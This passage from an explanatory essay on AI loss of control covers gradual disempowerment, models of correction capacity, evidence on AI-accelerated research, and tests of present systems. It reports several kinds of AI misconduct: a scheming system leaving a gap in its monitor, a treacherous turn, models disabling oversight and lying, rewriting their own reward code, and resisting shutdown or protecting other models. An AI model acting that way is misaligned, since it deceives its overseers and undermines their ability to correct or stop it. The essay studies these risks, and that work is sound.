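The loss of cultural influence might also be only relative. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. If the loss were absolute, people could no longer understand the culture around them, or it would work against them.

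### From profits to lobbying and back

The fifth claim turns these separate losses into a spiral. Suppose several AI companies sell software that does accountants' work.

1. The companies make large profits and spend some of the money on lobbying and campaign donations.
2. Legislators respond by dropping a rule that a qualified person must check and sign every audit.
3. Without the rule, firms replace their accountants faster.
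4. The AI companies sell more software, make larger profits and can afford more lobbying.

Meanwhile, the accountants have less money to give to campaigns, their professional body has fewer members, and they pay less tax, so politicians have less reason to listen to them. All of this could happen even if no AI system aims for it.

A loop like this can fade out or keep growing. If an extra $100 million of profit leads to another $50 million the next time round, then $25 million, the total approaches $200 million and the process dies out. If each $100 million leads to $110 million, every round is larger than the last. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think such loops exist, but they don't estimate which kind they are. The tobacco industry, their own example, spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes, but many governments eventually restricted smoking.

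A government could break the loop at any of its links. The first is probably the best place, because limiting companies' political spending wouldn't deprive the public of any of the benefits of AI, though this would be harder in the United States, where companies have a legal right to fund political activity. At the second link, a legislature could require a large majority to weaken the audit rule. At the third, it could make firms keep some human staff, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it, and that countries without the rule will gain an advantage. A tax on AI profits would act on the fourth link, though the government would then rely on those profits for revenue. Stopping the loop before it starts is less realistic because, as Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic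 AI Risks*, the starting point is AI that does useful work, which people want. All these measures are easier to pass before the companies have enough influence to block them.

In *From Economic to Political Power*, Khomyanin and Prüfer (2026) model a similar spiral mathematically. Firms win concessions by threatening to withdraw investment in infrastructure that a government relies on. The government then tolerates the firms' harmful activities, which damage democratic institutions, and that damage makes the government more tolerant still. In the model, countries with middling democracies decline fastest, but investment in public media or pressure from civil society can reverse the process. A 2024 dispute between Elon Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court prompted the work. The state won that dispute when Musk's social network, X, complied with the court's orders within weeks of being blocked.

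*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. But such a spiral needn't favour whoever has the most money. In the model from *Polarization by Design* (2025), cheaper persuasion gives a single elite reason to divide the public, but competition between two elites may either increase or reduce division.

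### Could people live on what they own?

Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages, but not that they would lose their economic power. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the people who own the data centres, software and land. If they are paid, competition should push their pay down to about what it costs to run them, because it is quick to build more computers and run more copies. They would then have little left to save, and governments could tax anything they earned above their running costs. People could also have AI systems invest for them, so they wouldn't lose out through lack of skill.

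This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth. But a worker with no savings would still lose all their income, and Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated.

Replying in the comments on Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit and some of his co-authors argued, among other things, that ordinary investors may miss the companies that grow most. At the time, most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But as another commenter replied, the rules that kept them out would also shut out most AI systems, so the rules favour rich people over other people but don't favour machines.

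Their point about property rights is better. Someone who lives entirely on investments depends much more on the state to protect her property than a worker does, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. Davidson suggests giving everyone a one-time sum of money and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then not depend on a new handout every year, but they would still need a government that respected their property.

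Kulveit also argued that owning something in name may give the owner little power over it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that the way English kings lost power looks more like a forcible takeover than a gradual one, because Charles I lost a war and was executed, and James II lost his throne.

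Davidson thinks people with money would also keep control of culture, because AI systems would have to produce what people were willing to pay for. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but still influence what Musk thinks. Much may depend on how persuasive content can get. If pro-human groups produced only 1% of content, but their content was as engaging as the rest, people could still choose the message they preferred.

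### Could aligned AI systems warn and represent people?

The United States and China lead in AI, and a small number of people run their governments and largest AI companies. Davidson doubts that these people would let themselves lose power if they had *aligned* AI systems, meaning ones that pursue the goals their users intend. Truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Other people could use AI systems to represent their political interests.

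Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people end up with most of the power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit disputes the first half of this. He thinks disempowerment could happen even with aligned AI, if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of. A government's systems would probably serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Davidson asks why those people wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. Having the systems serve a president personally would also be a problem, because it would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship.

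One co-author added that leaders might knowingly give up power. For example, someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. The more people took such deals, the harder it would be for others to compete without doing the same. Leaders today also ignore good advice, and negotiators who agree that a deal would benefit everyone can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

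The same co-author worried mainly that safe systems might perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition would stop people from using the safe ones. This may well be the most plausible route, but accepting it means accepting much of what Davidson claims, because people would then be relying on misaligned AI.

Davidson also made the best case he could against his own view. In it, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop selling truthful ones, and those who still warn of the danger sound as if they are attacking everyone else. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

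If a few people kept control of AI systems, most of humanity would have lost the means to correct them. But this wouldn't be loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because somebody would still control the systems.

### Could voters redistribute the gains?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, counters that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct money to those who lose their jobs. It adds that the economy might produce far more than it does now, so even a modest tax could support everyone.

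Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Suppose taxes on AI companies provide 90% of a government's revenue, and most citizens live on government payments. The government can threaten to stop those payments, and citizens can no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work or pay tax. Their economic security then depends entirely on their political influence, which automation may also be weakening.

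Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that people who lose economic influence also lose political influence. In many democracies they do little paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments treat them well because so many of them vote. But those governments still need the work and taxes of the pensioners' children, so the example doesn't show how well votes would protect people if the state needed nobody's work or taxes.

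*Crisis without Collapse* suggests that redistribution can last if institutions hold rulers to their promises, since a ruler who makes promises under threat of revolt may break them once the threat has passed. The welfare state and the right to vote are two such institutions. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly urges governments to pass taxes on AI now, while they still have reason to care what citizens want. Governments would still have to enforce these laws later, but repealing an established benefit is usually much harder than never introducing it.

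### How good a precedent are oil states?

The nearest real example of a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from oil or other natural resources. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the "intelligence curse" hypothesis that AI could make every industry work like oil extraction, because owners could produce wealth without workers.

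The precedent is imperfect, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A country's institutions before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, and many countries that lead in AI are democracies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* also overstates the harm when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are fairly prosperous but have little say in government, which makes the two countries better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

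But the comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because even they need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and Norway still taxes its workers heavily. We can't learn from Norway or the other oil states what a government would do if it could replace everyone.

### Models and evidence from 2026

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) models a self-reinforcing decline inside government. In the model, officials spend their time and money on visible crises and neglect prevention. Delegating to AI then erodes their ability to make decisions, much as it erodes skill in Park and colleagues' model. Beyond some threshold, rebuilding that ability would take more resources than any institution will commit.

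If ability erodes by 8% a year through delegation and 9% through disuse, the model crosses the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Faster rates shorten this to 8 to 12 years, and slower ones lengthen it to 40 to 50. Sahoo took the rates from studies of outsourcing, forgetting and similar subjects and didn't fit them to data on governments using AI. He counts it in the model's favor that every scenario reaches the threshold, but the scenarios differ only in how fast ability erodes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

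Sahoo also tests the idea on the US federal budget. By his classification, annual spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He calls this a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spends trillions of dollars a year. The percentages are presumably shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Officials weren't handing these decisions to AI for most of that period, so the figures show at most that prevention budgets can stay low after a crisis.

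*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a single person who follows an AI adviser's suggestion with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Since ε rises with use and falls with disuse, an adviser can use its current influence to gain more later. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who hears a suggested turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

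*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests how such effects might spread to society. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI assistants will probably outcompete those who work without them. If the assistants shift what these people produce away from what people value, culture and the economy could begin to drift while everyone still has a job. The study looked at individual users, so it can't confirm this hypothesis about institutions.

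Sahoo admits that a model of smooth decline can't represent revolutions or sudden changes of government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, sees this kind of omission as the main weakness of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leaves out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. These protests often had only a short-lived direct effect, but the workers threatened today include highly skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

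Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to suppress it. The order of events therefore matters. If large numbers of people lose their jobs while governments still rely on human soldiers, police and taxpayers, they will have a motive to resist and the means to do it. They may lack the means if governments automate their security forces first.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far these losses of influence have gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. They leave open what level of any of these would mean that people had lost too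 much influence to regain it.

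## Why the situation is said to keep getting worse

AI systems could gain resources, outpace the people who check them and become essential to hospitals and governments. People might still be able to correct them if monitoring, law and engineering improved fast enough, but the argument's fourth premise is that these won't. The fifth is that past some point, correction becomes impossible or causes more harm than people can accept.

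### What "getting worse" could mean

People who say that correction keeps getting harder might mean that it gets harder at every moment, so each month of delay leaves people worse off than the last. This version of the claim is the easiest to refute, because one clear improvement is enough. OpenAI found GPT-4o much easier to retire in February 2026 than in August 2025, and some recent models break out of test environments less often than their predecessors did. Defending the claim would require frequent measurements that never showed an improvement.

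A more moderate claim is that correction gets harder on average. A single year's results, good or bad, would be weak evidence about this trend. Testing it requires a long series of measurements, taken the same way each time across many systems. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of monitorability are only a start on such a series.

Correction might also stay about as easy as it is now until some threshold and then become very hard, as in Park and colleagues' model of collapsing skill. A record of successful corrections would then be little evidence that correction will stay easy, because people would have the same record right up to the threshold. They would need evidence about the mechanism to judge whether a threshold exists and roughly where it is.

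These claims also differ in what they imply about delay. If correction gets harder on average, waiting a year usually does moderate harm, which people can weigh against what they would learn in that time. If there is a threshold, waiting a year does almost no harm unless the threshold falls within that year, in which case people may lose nearly everything.

### How long a head start lasts

Suppose we could measure correction by the number of faults that people can find and fix in a year. At first, AI systems produce 1 unit of faults a year, and people have the capacity to fix 10. The need then doubles every year, as the systems multiply and take on harder work, while the capacity doubles only every three years. After t years:

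need = 2^t

capacity = 10 × 2^(t/3)

The two are equal when 2^(2t/3) = 10, which is after about five years. Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

| Assumptions | Years until the need overtakes the capacity |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.0 |
| Capacity starts 100 times larger than the need | 10.0 |
| Capacity doubles every two years | 6.6 |
| Need doubles every six months | 2.0 |
| Need and capacity both double every year | Never |
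| Need levels off at 20 | Never |

Making the head start ten times larger delays the crossing by only five years, while matching the growth rates prevents it. So the argument depends on a difference in growth rates that lasts long enough to use up the head start. Showing that AI systems are improving quickly, or that people's checks are weak today, doesn't establish this.

People in the model would also have trouble seeing the problem coming. They fix every fault for almost five years. Their unused capacity grows at first, from 9 units to 12 in the third year, even though the ratio of capacity to need is always falling. A government that tracked only unfixed faults or idle inspectors would have no reason to worry until quite late.

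The shortfall could be temporary. If the need levelled off at 50, it would overtake the capacity after five years, but the capacity would catch up after seven. People would have to live with some unfixed faults for about two years. The shortfall would become permanent only if something during those years destroyed their ability to recover, such as a system copying itself out of reach.

The model treats correction as a single quantity, though people might be good at noticing faults and bad at deciding what to do about them. It also assumes the two growth rates are independent. But companies already use AI to monitor AI, so whatever makes AI systems more capable may also increase the capacity for correction.

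### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

Nobody measures the need for correction directly, so the nearest evidence is how fast AI systems are improving. More capable systems tend to be given more work, and work that is harder to check. If AI also speeds up the research that improves it, the need for correction could grow faster each year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or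 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

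METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

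Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might have disagreed about it.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. That is a large assumption, since AI systems may write longer programs, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

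If faster progress doubled the growth rate of the need in the illustrative model, the need would overtake the capacity after two years instead of five. If AI doubled the growth rate of the capacity too, this would happen after two and a half years, and if AI helped mainly with correction, it might never happen. The result therefore depends crucially on how much AI speeds up monitoring and safety research compared with everything else, and METR's assessment doesn't provide that figure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been useful evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

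There is some evidence that AI helps less with correction. Later in November, METR updated its measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, adding tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

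Designing a good test is part of noticing that something is wrong, so this lag would hold back people's ability to correct AI while the need to do so kept growing. However, two tasks are a small sample, and software can check the results of plenty of useful safety work, such as whether an AI monitor caught a forbidden action.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor behind the lab's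 growing capabilities.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose researchers take 20 weeks to develop a new model, spending 4 weeks writing and debugging code and 16 waiting for training runs and tests. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the researchers will notice a large difference, but the project will still take 17 weeks, a speedup of less than a fifth.

Kavukcuoglu also connected self-improvement with a faster launch schedule. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. The four models were variants of one generation, so their release dates reflect the company's choice of schedule more than how fast their abilities grew. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview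 about its new models.

There is fairly good evidence that AI progress has accelerated at one leading company, weaker evidence that it has accelerated across the industry, and almost none about whether the ability to correct AI systems is keeping pace.

### Power that builds up inside a laboratory

Companies use their most advanced AI systems themselves before anyone else can, and may never release some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could let power accumulate without outsiders noticing. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so the company has a strong incentive to automate their work. The company furthest ahead gains most, because its better systems help it build even better ones. It may then prefer to keep its best systems to itself, since selling access would also help its competitors.

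The systems themselves might accumulate power if they are *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. For instance, a company might ask an AI system to run its training experiments, which requires computing power, passwords for the data, and permission to edit the training code. If the system does well, its managers let it start experiments without approval, and later ask it to improve the software that monitors other AI systems. Each permission is a sensible response to good work, but a scheming system could use them together to give its successor the same hidden goal and leave a gap in the monitor meant to detect that goal.

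A company might also use obedient systems to gain power that nobody outside it knows about. Stix and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress inside a company could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. In that case somebody would still control the systems, but regulators and voters could no longer notice what needed correcting.

This account describes a possible mechanism, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally. A laboratory is in some ways the easiest place to watch an AI system. It owns the computers, and its staff can record every command and examine the model's internal workings, which customers cannot do. For the scenario to happen, staff would have to hand this monitoring over to AI as well, or stop looking carefully because the system has been reliable. People are still involved in the most important parts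 of training, so they still have chances to notice problems.

### Would self-improvement last?

If AI systems kept making research faster, and faster research kept producing better AI systems, the need for correction might eventually grow too fast for anyone to keep up. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that such growth would last, because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. For example, continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

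Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though the systems doing the research keep improving. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, and progress keeps accelerating.

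Thorstad has other reasons for doubt. A research programme can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, such as a factory or a long experiment. Computer chips face physical limits on size and energy. Large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance. Chess programs' ratings, for example, rose steadily while their computing power grew exponentially. Because sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, Thorstad thinks its proponents need to give much stronger evidence than they have.

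The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that better tools have so far more than made up for harder problems, at least on tasks with clear answers. But one year of faster progress doesn't rule out a slowdown the next year.

Much of the fourth premise also survives Thorstad's case. In the illustrative model, the need grows at a constant rate, doubling every year, and still overtakes the capacity in five years. The premise would fail if the need levelled off in time, or if correction improved as fast as the need grew. Physical limits make it likely that AI progress will level off eventually, but we can't infer from them whether this will happen while people can still correct the systems. Good ideas for monitoring AI may get harder to find too.

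### Steady decline and sudden loss

The scheduler in the delivery firm became harder to replace a little at a time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a system that could end people's control at once because it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. How likely such a lead is depends partly on how fast AI improves. If AI abilities double every year, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has systems about 1.4 times as capable as theirs. If abilities double every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement are therefore also reasons to doubt that anyone would gain a decisive advantage this way.

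Bostrom combined this with the *treacherous turn*, in which a misaligned system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. In this scenario, a gradual increase in power would produce a sudden loss of control. Suppose a system values cooperation at 10, a successful attempt to seize control at 100, and a failed attempt at 0, because its developers would retrain it. It does better by cooperating while its chance of success is below 10%. If that chance rises smoothly from 1% to 9% over five years, the system's behaviour doesn't change, but when the chance reaches 11%, the system tries to seize control.

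This strategy is difficult, however. The system must hide its goal from researchers who can copy it, examine it and stage fake opportunities to escape. It must also judge its own chances well, since a system that overestimated them would attack too early and give people a warning. If 20 misaligned systems each had an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is 88%. Copies of a single model would be much less independent, and might all wait for the same moment.

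*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts *decisive* risks, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes a catastrophe, with *accumulative* ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and falls by 5 a year. A shock of 30 in the first year would do repairable damage, but the same shock after 15 years, when resilience is down to 25, would cause the society to collapse.

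In Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

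Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries during this decline, which fits the claim that things get worse on average. The decline also ends at a threshold, so gradual decline and sudden loss can be stages of one process. But the example is as much about collapse as about loss of control. People could launch that cyberattack with AI systems that followed their instructions exactly, and correction would fail because governments couldn't respond.

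Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed, yet humanity has survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but scientists also produced vaccines within a year and supply chains recovered, partly because the same connections let countries share research and goods. The example therefore supports the objection about as well as the reply.

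### Would anyone recognise the point of no return?

Pilots crossing an ocean can calculate before take-off where they will no longer have enough fuel to turn back, because they know how much fuel they carry, how fast the engines burn it and how far away the airport is. To find the point of no return for AI, people would need to know that every action still open to them would fail, and a failed attempt to shut a system down shows only that one method didn't work.

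Small errors matter a great deal in the illustrative model. If the need for correction is twice what people think, it overtakes the capacity after three and a half years instead of five. Uncertainty about growth rates matters more. If the need grew 1.1 times as fast as assumed, the crossing would come after 4.3 years, and if it grew 2.9 times as fast, after 1.3 years. Those multipliers are the ends of METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic. Measurement may also be getting worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

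It can be hard to tell whether AI has crossed a risk threshold, even one that a company defined in advance. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risks of automating its research. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

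If a company and an independent evaluator with access to its data can't agree on whether the company has crossed its own threshold, nobody should expect to identify when a whole society passes a point of no return. In a treacherous turn, people would find out only when the system acted, after the point had passed. In an accumulative decline, they might see every loss as it happened and still not know which one had made recovery impossible. Kasirzadeh hopes that monitoring could detect early warning signals, but does not specify them.

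People can act sensibly without knowing exactly where the point is. Engineers rarely know the exact weight that would bring down a bridge, so they set the legal limit far below their best estimate. A warning threshold for AI could work the same way, and Anthropic's was useful in this respect because the disagreement arose while both sides still thought the risk was low. Greater uncertainty requires a wider margin, which means giving up more of the benefits of AI to avoid a danger that may be far off. This tradeoff is the main difficulty for proposals to slow development.

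## What tests and incidents show about present systems

Whether people can correct AI systems depends partly on how the systems behave when somebody tries. Researchers have tested this in staged situations, and an unplanned example came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues review the evidence on each of their three conditions for active loss of control. On capability, they found early signs but nothing close to the level required. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But agents still failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

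The finding on propensity is less definite. Existing systems sometimes do things nobody intended. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user. It is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback developers use to train them.

An AI system's opportunity to escape human control depends on how critical its setting is, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with a cloud computing account has more opportunity than a customer service chatbot. People decide where to use a system and what access to give it, but Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push them to grant more access and spend less on safeguards.

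The February 2026 finding on capability has become outdated fastest, since by July agents were sustaining a joint attack for days. In May, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They concluded that AI behaviour that undermines control had become a major practical problem for safety testing. They also warned that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make it hard for people to verify the oversight itself. The participants were judging where research is needed and didn't measure how common the behaviour is.

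### How good the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that a power-seeking system would need. Three team members independently scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

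Each score was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. At least two scores of "reasonable" made its evidence strong, and mostly "caution" made it weak. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property into a verdict, so weaker studies that disagreed with a strong one could soften the result. Some studies covered several properties, which gave 25 assessments in all. Uuk and colleagues then repeated the exercise with stricter and more lenient scoring:

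| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Strict to lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carrying out plans on its own | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
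| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
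| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a system escape to find out whether it could. But low external validity can't fully explain the weak verdicts, because a study needs only two good scores out of three for its evidence to count as strong. The only study with two good scores found evidence *against* situational awareness. The studies that found dangerous properties also had problems with what they measured or how much of it they covered.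 For instance, most of the deception studies strongly prompted the model towards deception, so they don't show whether it would deceive without prompting.

One reward-hacking study trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some models went on to rewrite the program that calculated their own reward. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour.

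The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and the conclusion about situational awareness already looks dated. When Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo concluded the tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it's the part that most affects whether people can trust test results. Uuk and colleagues also left out passive loss of control, so their conclusion doesn't apply to cases like the delivery firm's.

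### Do AI systems resist being switched off?

In a 2025 experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

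The models may have resisted shutdown only because they were trying to finish their task. When a team at Google DeepMind gave three models clearer instructions, including how to comply, none of them resisted. They still didn't resist when the team added that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time the shutdown request came after they had finished the mathematics. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted then too.

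Defenders of the loss-of-control argument can accept this explanation, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct. The coffee-fetching machine resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. But the source of the resistance affects how easily people can remove it. If it comes from a task in the instructions, an operator can add that shutdown comes first, though this might not be enough if the resistance comes from a goal the model acquired in training. The 2025 results fit the first case better, although nobody can foresee every conflict between a task and an order to stop.

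Thorstad adds that no serious harm was at stake in the experiment, that it used a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from it. They matter less to an argument about correction, because an agent that misreads an order to stop is harder to correct whatever its motive.

Some other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect *other* models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

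More recent tests cover a wider range of situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 trials on seven models, inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work and giving the agents a way to check whether the requests were genuine. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on a set of software repairs, 1.4% on sessions with real developers and 3.6% on command-line tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, saying that they had work to finish.

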